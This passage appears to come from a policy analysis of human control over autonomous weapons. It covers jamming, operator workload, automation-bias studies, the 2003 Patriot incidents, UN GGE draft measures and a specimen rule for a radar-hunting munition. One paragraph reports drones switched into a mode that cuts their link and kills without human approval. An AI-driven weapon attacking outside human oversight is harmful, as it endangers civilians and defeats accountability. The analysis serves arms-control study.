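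How much control the pilot loses depends on what the drone does after the link fails. At 100 km/h, a drone covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. If civilians arrived at random every 30 minutes on average, as in the busier area of the earlier example, the chance that one would enter in that time would be about 1%, and the pilot's judgement about the truck would still be recent. If the drone instead loses the truck and searches for another for ten minutes, the same calculation gives a chance of 28%, and no person has looked at the second vehicle.

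Engineers can also protect the link by using optical fibre instead of radio. Both armies in Ukraine fly drones that unspool a thin fibre behind them, which radio jammers cannot affect. The pilot sees the target until impact, so these drones meet even the strict form of the continuous reading. But the fibre can snag or break, and the spool adds weight and limits the drone's range. A munition that searches for radars a hundred kilometres behind the front therefore cannot use a fibre link.

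A rule could also require a weapon to break off its attack whenever the link fails, which would be technically easy. Armed forces resist this because an enemy could then stop the weapon with a jammer. Where there is jamming, weapons that depend on radio can therefore meet the continuous reading only if their users accept that the weapons will often fail. The drone that hits its pilot's chosen truck still meets the every-step reading, but a long-range munition does not if it cannot send its proposed target to anyone for approval.

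### Attention

An operator with enough time and a good link may still have too many decisions to make. Suppose one person supervises 20 loitering munitions, each of which proposes a target every five minutes, and a proper review takes 30 seconds. Four proposals then arrive every minute, and reviewing them takes two minutes. If she takes them in order, a proposal that arrives ten minutes into the operation waits ten minutes for its review. She can keep up only by spending 15 seconds on each, without a pause, or by approving half of them without reviewing them.

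Ten munitions would exactly fill her time if their proposals arrived evenly. They rarely will, since several munitions may find the same convoy together. For proposals that arrive at random, a standard result in queueing theory gives the average wait before a review begins as

ρs / (2(1 − ρ)),

where s is the length of a review and ρ is the share of her time that reviews take up. With eight munitions ρ is 0.8 and the average wait is one minute. Together with the review itself, 90 seconds pass between proposal and decision, and a truck at 50 km/h has driven 1.25 km.

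A commander can solve this problem by assigning more people. If three operators divided the 20 munitions equally, each would be busy two thirds of the time, and the average wait would fall to 30 seconds. The workload also depends on the assumed number of proposals. Over an empty desert, each munition might find something once an hour, and a single operator could review everything in ten minutes per hour. Workload therefore makes the every-step reading unworkable only for armed forces that want one person to run many weapons in a busy area. Many do, because saving personnel is one of the attractions of autonomy. Hepworth and colleagues list a rising ratio of robots to people among the pressures they believe move the human role from control to command.

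The continuous reading is hard to satisfy when one operator watches many screens, even though it seems less demanding because she only has to notice when something goes wrong. If she looks at each of 20 screens for three seconds, a full round takes a minute. When a munition dives for 15 seconds, she will turn to the right screen during the dive in only one case in four. An alarm could direct her attention, but then the software would determine which dives she checks.

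People with too little to do find it hard to stay alert for hours, and they respond slowly when something finally happens. An American general responsible for training air-defence crews described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked with the Patriot air-defence system for more than 35 years, quotes him in *Patriot Wars* (2017) and considers it unrealistic to expect people monitoring automated systems to stay vigilant for long periods.

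### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is unwarranted reliance on a machine's advice. It can make people miss what the machine fails to report, or follow the machine when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both errors in 1999 with students in a simulated flight task. All the students had instruments, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event that the instruments showed, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it.

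In their 2024 paper *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn examined who is most prone to this bias. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If soldiers react the same way, a short introductory course might make them trust AI more without improving their judgement.

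Colin Holbrook and colleagues studied a task closer to a decision to kill in *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill*, also from 2024. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to say from memory whether the one in front of them was an enemy or a civilian, and whether to fire. A robot then gave a randomly generated answer, and participants could change theirs. When the two answers differed, participants reversed their decision in most cases. Their accuracy fell from roughly 70% to roughly 50%, about the level of chance.

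These participants were not trained operators and nobody would die if they were wrong, so the percentages do not apply to a command post. The images also flashed by quickly, which gave people good reason to doubt their memory. But operators with a blurred picture and only a few seconds doubt themselves for similar reasons. The results suggest that a second opinion from a machine can replace human judgement even when the person has already formed one. GCSP drew the same conclusion for the GGE, warning that people defer more to a system the more autonomous it is, so their control may become nominal. It asked that "human control" require the understanding and capacity to engage critically with the system's suggestions.

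### The Patriot incidents of 2003

The best-documented case of this in war, now more than twenty years old, involves the Patriot missile system. The Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each launch, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. Its designers took the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Friendly aircraft rarely fly that high, but many fly where the Patriot operates. Hawley calls the logic "brittle" because it copes badly with ambiguous cases, and criticises the automatic mode for giving operators few points at which to influence an engagement.

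During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in March 2003. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot classified the descending aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The Tornado's automatic identification signal had probably failed without the crew's knowledge. The Patriot's operators had about one minute to decide, and they fired. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They also lacked a wider picture of the airspace, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

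Commanders then ordered the batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. The second incident, the loss of an American F/A-18, happened under this procedure. As Hawley tells it, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. He had forgotten, or did not know, that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no missile and hit the aircraft.

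Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts eleven engagements by American Patriot units in that war, nine against enemy missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, compared the nine missiles with some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. The units therefore mistakenly engaged only about one friendly flight in 20,000, but because enemy missiles were so rare, those two mistakes made up 18% of all engagements. A crew can thus have excellent reasons to trust a system in general and still need to distrust it when it proposes to fire.

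Both strict readings were nearly satisfied on paper. A crew decided to launch at the Tornado. In the F/A-18 case, the operators could still have aborted the interceptor in flight, and an army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not ending the engagement. Hawley thought the reprimand was unfair and the board was judging with hindsight. By 2017, American rules had required "positive human control" over such systems for about two decades, but nobody had clearly defined it. In Hawley's experience, developers and commanders considered the requirement met by little more than "a warm body" at the control station.

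The incidents do not prove the life-cycle reading right either. Operational tests had already shown that the Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but according to Hawley, the developers did not fully correct the problem and the crews' training did not cover it. Engineers and trainers had years to exercise control and failed to do so, which shows that having more time at the early stages does not ensure that people use it.

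The official remedies differed. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more oversight and control, with better software, displays and training. Hawley agreed about training but doubted that people could reliably supervise a nearly autonomous system. He still supported automation for defence against many missiles at once, when operators who control the system too closely may be overwhelmed. During the war, the air force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence and required its own approval for each launch. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time for this, so the decision "took Patriot out of the fight". No more missiles came, so the coalition never learned what harm the extra control would have done.

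People also make wrong decisions when no automatic mode is involved. In December 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two F/A-18s for threats, fired at both and shot one down. Investigators found that the captain's decision to engage was "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose. U.S. Fleet Forces Command blamed a lack of joint training with the carrier group, a lack of cohesion within it, and a crew that did not challenge the captain forcefully enough. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) also describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. A rule requiring a person at every step would have changed little in this case, because the captain made the decision to fire.

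Limits of attention therefore do more to weaken actual human control under both strict readings than to prevent formal compliance. A state can always place someone at the console and record an approval. That person's ability to refuse depends on workload, training and what the screen shows. A government can improve all three if it is willing to pay, but it cannot add time to respond to an incoming missile in the same way.

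### From "cannot be done" to "cannot be required"

Opponents of a strict rule can use these limits to make a legal argument. Nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, and crews sometimes cannot control a weapon at every stage, so a treaty cannot require them to.

A treaty can require human control even if control is impossible in some conditions, because it can forbid people to use the weapon in those conditions. Nobody driving at 100 km/h in thick fog can stop in time for a pedestrian, but the law does not excuse a driver for that reason. It expects her to slow down or stay at home. A commander who cannot control a munition in a crowded town can likewise decide not to launch it. Varella's record of the GGE's online meeting in May 2025 includes a version of this view from the Interagency Institute, which said that human control is meaningful only while the tempo of operations stays within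 human cognitive limits. Ireland wanted to prohibit weapons over which people cannot keep context-appropriate judgement and control.

Some duties in existing law depend on what is feasible, and others do not. The duty to verify targets covers only what is "feasible", so it requires less when verification is impossible. The ban on indiscriminate attacks has no such qualification, so a commander who cannot direct an attack at a military objective must not attack. States that negotiate a duty of control can choose either model. A duty to exercise control at every stage would forbid anything too fast for people to control, unless it were limited to what is feasible, in which case the ship's gun would remain lawful in automatic mode.

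However, the fog comparison fails for defence, because a driver can avoid the danger by stopping, while the crew of a ship under attack cannot stop a missile by holding fire. A ban on uncontrolled fire would leave the crew to rely on luck or slower weapons, and few navies would accept that. This objection is strong, but it supports making an exception for defence rather than rejecting the whole rule.

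Such an exception needs careful limits. For the GGE, iPRAW, an international panel of researchers on autonomous weapons, compared two equally autonomous systems. One intercepts incoming munitions, and people can control it through its design and by supervising it after activation. The other also fires back at the place the munitions came from. Before it does, someone must understand the situation there and make a legal judgement, because the enemy may have fired from beside a school.

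Campaigners who accept defensive guns rely on similar reasons. Bode and Watts report that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots said these guns operate within tight parameters in relatively controlled surroundings, target munitions and not people, and can be overridden by a human. The last reason is weak when the crew has six seconds to act. The other two are good, but they do not cover everything these guns can do. The latest Phalanx can also engage helicopters and small boats, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15*. A boat at 40 knots needs more than three minutes to cover 4 km, which gives the crew ample time to consider whether it carries attackers or fishermen. An exception should therefore depend on whether the target is a munition, not on whether a navy calls the weapon defensive. Such an exception would still rely on correct classification, and the Patriot's software had classified the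 Tornado as a missile.

The other counter-argument is that enemies may ignore the rule. If one side waits for human approval and the other does not, the side that obeys may lose, so its government may refuse to sign. An enemy could also remove the approval step by changing software, which outsiders would find hard to detect. Taken far enough, this argument would rule out almost any restriction on weapons, yet states have accepted many despite the risk of cheating. The argument is stronger for uses where the required control puts the side that obeys at a greater military disadvantage.

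Jamming puts an army that follows the continuous reading at a severe disadvantage. If Bondar's estimates are roughly right, an army that required a live link until impact would need about five times as many drones for each successful strike as an enemy with terminal guidance. Even a government that cares about the law would hesitate to accept this in a war for its survival. Requiring the pilot to choose the particular truck before the drone takes over would be a much smaller disadvantage, because the drone could still fly through the jamming. The army would lose only the drone's ability to search for another truck on its own.

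## What duties a rule covering every stage could contain

A rule that covers every stage can require different things at different stages. An engineer who tests a munition's seeker needs a different duty from an officer who draws its search area. Diplomats, the ICRC and the Pentagon have already written many such duties, and a drafter could assemble a rule from them.

### Where the duties come from

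In December 2025 the GGE on LAWS listed five measures by which states should ensure human judgement and control. By July 2026 four remained, as subparagraphs (a) to (d) of paragraph 36 of the draft report. The ICRC urged states to keep them in full detail. In a statement to the group on 1 September, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the organisation summarised the four:

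- a responsible chain of command, in which a human can assess legal obligations and ethical considerations
- limits on how large an operation may be and on what the weapon may attack, where, for how long and how often
- a guarantee that nobody but a human can alter the weapon's targets or mission parameters
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon

The measure that had disappeared would have kept autonomous weapons within a defined perimeter and restricted them to "military objects".

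The group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on 4 September. In the text delegates discussed hours earlier, paragraph 36 still dealt with mission parameters and paragraph 37 with legal reviews. The report is not a treaty. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the paragraphs create no new obligations, even where they use the word "must". Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the report falls short of the progress the group had made but is a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

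The American Directive 3000.09 is in force, but it binds only the Department of Defense. It does not apply to the CIA, which has also used armed drones (Human Rights Watch, 2023). The Congressional Research Service (2026) confirmed in March that the department had last updated the directive in January 2023. In June a presidential memorandum ordered a new version within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed on 3 September, but by early December the department had published no revision, so the 2023 text is the current public version, though it may change soon. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary in June that a rapid update could compress testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

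### Design and testing

The first duty is to test the weapon in the conditions in which soldiers will use it, and to correct or restrict it if it performs badly. The state bears this duty and carries it out through the developer and a test authority.

The Department of Defense requires realistic tests of autonomous weapons against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. It counts jamming, decoys and operators' mistakes among the causes of failure. Before a weapon enters service, testers must also show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The Geneva draft of July 2026 called for tests in realistic and variable environments. It also required the weapon's operation to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, four words absent from the December draft.

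A state would breach the duty if it tested a seeker only in clear air, without jammers or decoys, and then sent it to a front full of both. It would also breach the duty by ignoring the test results. Under the December draft, the purpose of testing is to understand the weapon's capabilities and limitations. The Patriot's developers could have said they met this requirement, since their tests had revealed that the system misclassified aircraft, but they did not fully fix the problem. A drafter should therefore add a duty to correct the problems that testing reveals.

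"Realistic" is an open standard. A drafter could make part of it precise by setting a maximum error rate, but proving a low rate takes many trials. Suppose the rule lets a munition mistake a civilian radar for a military one at most once in 100 encounters. If the true error rate were exactly 1%, the chance of *n* encounters without a mistake would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at *n* = 299. Testers who want to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1% therefore need 299 encounters in a row without a mistake. For a limit of one in 1,000, they need 2,995.

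States have set a maximum failure rate in a treaty before. The CCW's amended protocol on mines allows no more than 10% of remotely delivered anti-personnel mines to fail to self-destruct within 30 days. But a mine's timer works much the same everywhere, whereas a radar-seeking munition's errors depend on which radars are nearby. Even a perfect record around airport radars doesn't show how the munition will react to a fishing fleet's radars.

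### Legal review and acquisition

Before a weapon enters service, the state must review whether its use would be lawful. Parties to Additional Protocol I already have this duty under Article 36, but the December draft said only that states "should" conduct reviews, and described them as something states do "in addition to their legal obligations". Stop Killer Robots (2026), which wanted the whole list of life-cycle measures to become the basis for legal rules, asked the group to delete that phrase. By 4 September, paragraph 37 used "must", though Türkiye read this as referring to each state's own obligations.

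The duty to review a weapon's legality is close to a precise rule, because a lawyer either reviewed the weapon in time or didn't. The American directive requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and another before fielding. The early review matters for control because lawyers who learn then that nobody will be able to recall a munition can still ask for a radio link that would allow it. Such a change is harder to make by the second review, when the state has spent most of the money.

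Software updates make the rule less precise. A manufacturer might, for example, send an update that allows the radar munition to recognise fuel trucks as well. Under the December draft, states should review modifications that have a "significant impact" on identification, selection and engagement or on the expected effects. The directive requires a new senior review if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. A state that relied on the old review to cover the fuel trucks would breach either version. But a manufacturer that releases a small update every week could change a weapon greatly in a year without any single update being significant. A rule could require a review after any change to the target library or the matching software, but lawyers would then have to review many trivial updates.

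Under the December draft, states are also to refrain from making, buying, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that they cannot use lawfully. They may keep a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures, but must destroy them once they are no longer needed. A breach is easy to recognise once someone has established that the state cannot use the weapon lawfully, but that finding depends on the legal review.

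The United States also requires named senior officials to give approval, which makes it clear who answers for the decision. But the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this requirement in cases of "urgent military need". Human Rights Watch wanted the Defense Department to limit such waivers and make its reviews transparent. Congress has since required the department to notify it of any waiver. Outsiders still know little about how the process works, and DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has said little about which weapons it has reviewed. A treaty should not copy the waiver, because almost every military need is urgent in a war.

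### Training

The armed forces must make sure that the people who order, plan and carry out attacks understand what the weapon can and cannot do. The December draft extends this requirement to the whole responsible chain of command, so both the colonel who orders a strike and the crew that carries it out need training. The American services must certify that operators have been trained and must review the training periodically.

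Requiring a certificate turns part of the duty to train crews into a precise rule. A commander who assigns an uncertified crew breaks that rule even if the crew performs well. Whether the training was adequate remains a matter of judgement, since crews can complete training that teaches them to trust the system, as the Patriot crews of 2003 did.

The December draft also calls on states to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible", but doesn't specify a measure. A lecture on automation bias would probably not be enough, since people who knew a little about AI relied on it too much in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment. Instructors could instead plant errors in the machine's proposals during exercises, and a rule could set the share of these errors that a crew must catch.

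### Planning the mission

The Geneva texts are most specific about planning. The people responsible for using the weapon must be able to anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting target types, duration, area and the number of engagements. This part is also the least controversial. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the group's 2023 report already called for limits on targets, duration and scope.

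A commander who sets no time limit breaches a precise rule. If she allows a week-long search of a whole province, she has set a limit, and she can breach only the standard about anticipating effects. The American directive is weaker here. It requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions", and otherwise to stop or ask the operator for further input. The requirement to stop or ask is useful, but a commander who intends a week-long search of a province would comply with the directive.

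The ICRC would insert its restriction to "military objectives by nature" as paragraph 36(b) *bis*. It treats "military objects" in the December draft as an earlier version of this limit, but that phrase was less clear because the treaty term is "military objectives". The ICRC (2026) warned that existing constraints on where armed forces use these weapons, and against what, are loosening. If so, drafters cannot rely on armed forces to keep observing limits that no rule requires.

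### Activation

None of the four measures deals with activation separately. The closest one requires a human in the chain of command to assess the legal obligations, but she could do that days before the launch. A drafter could add Article 36's old demand for a positive action by a human operator, and require the operator to confirm that the planners' assumptions still hold.

The officer who activates the weapon would bear this duty. She would breach it by launching the weapon using outdated information about the area, and a commander would breach it by letting a sensor network launch munitions automatically. The duty would be a precise rule if it set a maximum age for the information, and a standard if it only required the information to be "recent".

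American combatant commanders must use autonomous weapons in ways consistent with the weapons' design, testing, certification and operator training. This makes the results of the earlier stages binding on the later ones. For example, nobody should launch a munition in heavy rain if engineers never tested its seeker in those conditions. Without this requirement, a state could perform every stage well on paper while its soldiers used the weapon in untested conditions.

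For the ship's gun, activation means switching on the automatic mode, which may stay on for hours. The duty would mean little if one confirmation lasted a whole voyage, so the rule would have to require a new one at regular intervals, such as at each change of watch.

### Search and engagement

Two duties apply while the weapon operates alone. The first, under the December draft, is that the system must not be able to significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. Developers bear most of this duty because they decide what the software can alter. They would breach it if the munition could extend its own search area after finding no target.

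Türkiye declared that paragraph 36(d) still allows autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a human has authorised. This is sensible, since a munition that avoids a storm has not changed its mission. But the duty then protects civilians only if the original parameters were narrow, because a munition authorised to attack any vehicle in a province could attack civilian vehicles without any change to its parameters.

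Under the other duty, States should make sure that someone can deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner and/or" that it destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself. Because of the "and/or", a timer alone satisfies this duty. A timer keeps a lost munition from endangering farmers a month later, but one set for forty minutes does not protect refugees who enter the area ten minutes after launch. The duty to provide a timer is precise, whereas nobody has defined "timely".

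The operator also has a duty. If she learns of the refugees and the weapon has a working recall function, she must use it, as Article 57(2)(b) already requires.

### Assessment and investigation

After an attack, the armed forces must find out what the weapon hit and deal with any mistakes. Under the December draft, states "must ensure effective internal mechanisms" to investigate, report and respond to incidents that may involve violations of IHL. A state with no such mechanism would breach a fairly precise rule, but the requirement that the mechanism be "effective" is a standard. How investigators could prove what a human did is a separate problem.

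A trigger limited to violations of IHL is too narrow for a rule about control. Mistakenly attacking one's own side is not normally a violation, so the Patriot incidents might not have required any investigation. A munition that left its search area and exploded in an empty field might not require one either, although the next one might explode in a village. A treaty could instead require an investigation after an "unintended engagement", a term from the American directive. It means that a weapon struck someone or something its commanders or operators did not mean to attack, or caused unacceptable collateral damage. The directive uses the term mainly for design and testing, and contains no duty to investigate each case.

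Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) holds that meaningful accountability is only possible if people have meaningful control over the weapon. An investigation can still be useful without that control. If investigators find that nobody could have stopped the munition, the ministry can ground others like it.

### What the strict readings would add

All the duties described so far fit the life-cycle reading. Governments that prefer the every-step or continuous reading would need to add duties that apply during search and engagement, and each addition would exclude different weapons.

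| Addition | What the weapon needs | What it would exclude |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each target | A way to send its proposal back, and time to wait for an answer | The ship's gun in automatic mode; munitions out of radio contact; sea mines |
| A permanent link, with the attack broken off if it fails | A channel that survives jamming until impact | Long-range munitions in jammed areas; sea mines |
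| A veto, with at least ten seconds to use it | A warning to the operator, and a delay before firing | The ship's gun against the fastest missiles; munitions out of radio contact; sea mines |

Requiring the link would also prohibit the drone that flies its last 500 metres on its own, but only if the rule covered weapons that are not autonomous.

Approval and veto both need a communications link, but only at the moment of decision. A munition could search in radio silence, which helps hide it from the enemy, and transmit only after finding a possible target. If the message does not get through, a munition that needs approval holds its fire, so an enemy can protect a radar by jamming the link. A munition subject only to a veto attacks anyway, and the operator cannot stop it. A veto is therefore weakest where communications are poor, unless the rule requires the munition to confirm that the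 operator has received its warning before it attacks.

The minimum time is also essential to a veto, because without it a two-second warning would count as a chance to veto. With a minimum of ten seconds, the Phalanx could still engage the slower missile in the earlier illustration, which leaves about 18 seconds, but not the faster one, which leaves 6.

American policy gives developers an incentive to include a human override. The Defense Department exempts certain weapons from senior review if an operator supervises them and can terminate engagements, but only when they defend against attack and target only materiel, such as missiles and vehicles. Developers of such weapons can therefore avoid a slow review by including an override. A treaty could create a similar incentive by requiring more tests and tighter limits for weapons that nobody can stop. Armed forces would find this easier to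 accept because it would not ban any weapon outright, but it would be less satisfactory to governments that consider an override essential.

### A specimen rule for the radar-hunting munition

A commander wants to destroy air-defence radars in a remote desert 60 km away. Her munitions fly at 180 km/h and carry a radio that the enemy may jam. The figures below are invented and only illustrate what a complete set of duties might look like.

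| Stage | Specimen limit | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Design and testing | 299 encounters with civilian radars without a mistaken match, including encounters under jamming | Test authority |
| Legal review and acquisition | Approval for three types of military radar; a new review if the list or the matching software changes | Ministry's chief lawyer |
| Training | A certificate for the current software; the crew finds 9 of 10 errors planted in mission files | Unit commander |
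| Planning | A search box of 10 by 10 km, 40 minutes in the air, three munitions per order | Commander who signs the order |
| Activation | A picture of the area no more than 30 minutes old | Officer who launches |
| Search and engagement | No change to the limits by the software; disarming after 40 minutes; obedience to a recall whenever the radio works | Developer for the mechanism, operator for the recall |
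| Assessment and investigation | A report within 24 hours; no further launches with the same software after an unintended engagement | Commander, then investigators from outside the unit |

The rule needs both time limits because the commander's information starts to go out of date when the reconnaissance aircraft takes its picture, before she launches. If the rule limited only the flight time, an officer could launch using yesterday's picture and still comply. With both limits, the picture is 30 + 40 = 70 minutes old at the last possible moment of the attack. If a civilian enters the area once a day on average, as in the remote area of the earlier example, the chance that nobody has entered by then is exp(−70/1,440), or about 95%. In the busier area, where someone enters every 30 minutes on average, the chance is only about 10%. There the commander would need shorter limits, continuous observation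 with a reliable way to recall the weapon, or a different weapon.

The munition can stay within the search box only as accurately as it can navigate. It takes 20 of the 40 minutes to reach the desert. Suppose the enemy then jams satellite navigation, and the munition's position estimate drifts by 50 metres a minute. After 20 minutes of searching, it may be 1 km outside the box without detecting the error, so no software limit will stop it. The commander must therefore check an area that extends 1 km beyond the box on every side. This increases the area from 100 to 144 square kilometres, and the reconnaissance staff's work by 44%.

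The limit on the number of attacks has to apply to each order. Each munition destroys itself when it strikes, so a limit of one attack per munition would have no effect, and a commander could still launch fifty at once. With a limit of three per order, she would have to reassess the situation before launching a fourth.

An officer who launches a munition using a picture that is two hours old breaches the activation rule, even if the munition hits a military radar in empty desert and harms nobody. If everyone keeps to the limits but a family drives into the area after the picture was taken and dies beside the radar, nobody has breached the specimen rule or, probably, the law of armed conflict. Compliance depends on what people did given what they could know, so the rule would reduce such deaths without preventing all of them.

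If the munition strikes a civilian weather radar, the last stage matters most. Investigators may find that an officer added the wrong type to the target list, that the crew missed the error, or that the testers never tried this model. Different people would be responsible in each case. Under a general duty of control, they could all blame one another.

These limits would make the weapon less useful. A munition that could search for hours would have to stop after twenty minutes, and enemy radar crews would soon learn to switch off their radars for half an hour. The commander could send another munition after taking a new picture, but she would need more munitions and reconnaissance. A poorer army might have neither, and would then have to give up this way of attacking.

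### One standard for all stages

The shortest rule would apply a single standard from design to investigation. The December draft has such a clause, which calls for states to ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control across the lifecycle" of autonomous weapons.

A clause like this does not go out of date, because it covers new weapons that a list written in 2026 may miss, such as a swarm that chooses its own launch times. It also leaves no gaps between stages. Governments with very different weapons can agree on an open standard more easily than on specific figures.

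But it does not specify what any particular person must do. A tester cannot tell from it how many trials to run, and an officer cannot tell how old her information may be. It also allows good work at one stage to excuse bad work at another. A government could argue that its superb testing makes up for a search without a time limit, and critics would have no clear basis in the clause for rejecting that argument. Proportionality at least requires a single judgment from people planning a single attack, whereas a duty of control over twenty years of development and use involves hundreds of people, each of whom can reasonably think that someone else was responsible.

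### A general principle with listed measures

Paragraph 36 combines a general requirement of human judgement and control with specific measures, which set a minimum for what that requirement involves. A state that fields a munition with neither a timer nor a recall function has failed to take a listed measure, however "context-appropriate" is interpreted. The December draft introduces the list with "inter alia", so other measures may be necessary too. The general requirement therefore also covers a commander who observes every listed limit but sends the munition into a town on market day.

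The list's main weakness is that it contains no figures. A state could comply with a duty to limit duration and area by setting limits as loose as a week and a whole province. A treaty could hardly set the figures itself, because forty minutes may be too strict at sea and far too long near a refugee camp. One solution is to require each state to set figures for every type of weapon before using it, and to bind its commanders to them. An officer who exceeded those figures would breach a precise rule. A careless government could still set loose limits, and other states would have to rely on the general principle to object.

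A list of duties also encourages people to treat them as paperwork. A staff officer with eight munitions to launch may copy the limits from yesterday's order without looking at the map. Every system of safety rules carries this risk. No wording can guarantee that the officer will think about the limits, but the risk is a reason to require a fresh confirmation at activation.

### Bright lines

A rule could instead prohibit certain weapons or targets regardless of how much control anyone has. The ICRC's proposed ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, which would become paragraph 35 *bis*, does this. A lawyer can apply most of it by looking at what sets the weapon off, without having to judge whether an operator understood the software or had enough time to think. The ban covers both design and use, so an army could not buy an anti-tank munition and then load it with a target profile for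 people. In an advocacy paper, the ICRC (2026) adds that new rules would give developers clarity and help them avoid costly redesigns.

Any bright-line rule prohibits some harmless uses. An army might clear a fenced border strip of civilians, warn everyone, and let a gun fire at whoever enters. The ban would apply even if the gun never hit a civilian. The ICRC can answer that the gun would fire at a soldier who entered the strip to surrender, because its sensor could not detect that he was surrendering. This is a good reason to accept a rule that is somewhat too broad, though a government with a long and dangerous border may weigh it differently.

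The line also misses harmful cases. It does not protect a truck driver, because the munition's profile represents a truck. It also does not protect the patients of the clinic next to the radar. In some cases, it is unclear where the line falls. A tank's profile does not represent people, although a crew sits inside, but a motorcycle's profile may include its rider's heat and outline. Restricting targets to objects that are military by nature would exclude most motorcycles, but would be similarly unclear for an army truck that looks just like a civilian one to a sensor.

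JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that the UN and the ICRC called for bans on anti-personnel autonomous weapons and on unpredictable ones. Whether a weapon targets people is mostly a question of fact, but whether it is unpredictable depends on how much uncertainty the law tolerates, which somebody has to judge for each weapon and place. The second ban is therefore an open standard rather than a bright line, and it needs testing and limits to give it content.

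The ICRC would add its bright lines to the control measures in paragraph 36, so the radar munition could target only military radars and would still need limits on time and area. This combination covers more cases than either part alone, but governments would have to agree on more. Human Rights Watch also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but told the group in September that this change could wait for the treaty negotiations.

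## How anyone could tell whether control was exercised

Most of the duties in such a rule concern what people did and what the software allowed, and neither is visible on the weapon. One of two identical munitions may wait for an operator to approve its target while the other attacks by itself, because the crew chose a different setting. Someone who sees both dive at a radar station cannot tell which one needed an operator's approval.

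Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, warned that turning a remotely controlled weapon into an autonomous one might take only a software switch. A Ukrainian drone developer has since described such a switch in use. He said that around mid-2024 ten drones in "Terminator mode" cut their own radio link, searched for Russian soldiers and killed them, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Ukraine has not confirmed this. Drones without a link may leave no operator logs or video, so a government can easily deny what they did.

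Investigators can sometimes tell from a weapon's hardware whether human control was possible. On 6 July 2026 Russian drones hit a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian experts found cameras and small Nvidia computers in the drones, but no antennas. If so, nobody could have approved a target after launch. The experts also said they could read the code and see which kinds of target the software recognised. All of this evidence comes from one side in the war. Even if the drones had carried antennas, that would not have shown that anyone used them to approve a target.

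### Tests for nominal control

Control is nominal if a human is formally in charge but lacks the time, information or authority to change the outcome. GCSP warned the GGE in 2024 that such oversight would make a weapon appear lawful without working as a safeguard. Four things help to distinguish nominal control from real control: how long the human spent on each decision, what information they were shown, how often they refused, and whether they had the power to stop the attack.

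No single minimum time suits every decision. Ten seconds may be enough for a captain who has watched a missile approach for a minute, but it is far too short to find out whether a man named in a database belongs to an armed group. A useful test compares the time people took with the time a proper check takes.

Extra time to review a target does not help if the only information available is wrong. On 28 February 2026 an American missile destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, where Iranian authorities counted 168 dead. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) cites a Military Times investigation that identified outdated data, which still listed the building as a military compound, as a likely cause. However long an officer studied that entry, she would have needed a recent picture or another independent source to find the error.

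A reviewer's refusal rate means little until someone compares it with the machine's error rate. Suppose a system is wrong about one proposal in ten. A reviewer who catches every error and makes none of her own refuses 10% of the proposals. If she refuses only 0.5%, she has caught at most one error in twenty. But if the system errs once in a thousand proposals, even a careful reviewer would refuse almost nothing. A reviewer who knows about this comparison could cheat by refusing proposals at random at the system's error rate, such as one in ten for the first system. Planting 20 false proposals among the real ones would expose him, because he would refuse about two of them, while someone who really checks might refuse 18.

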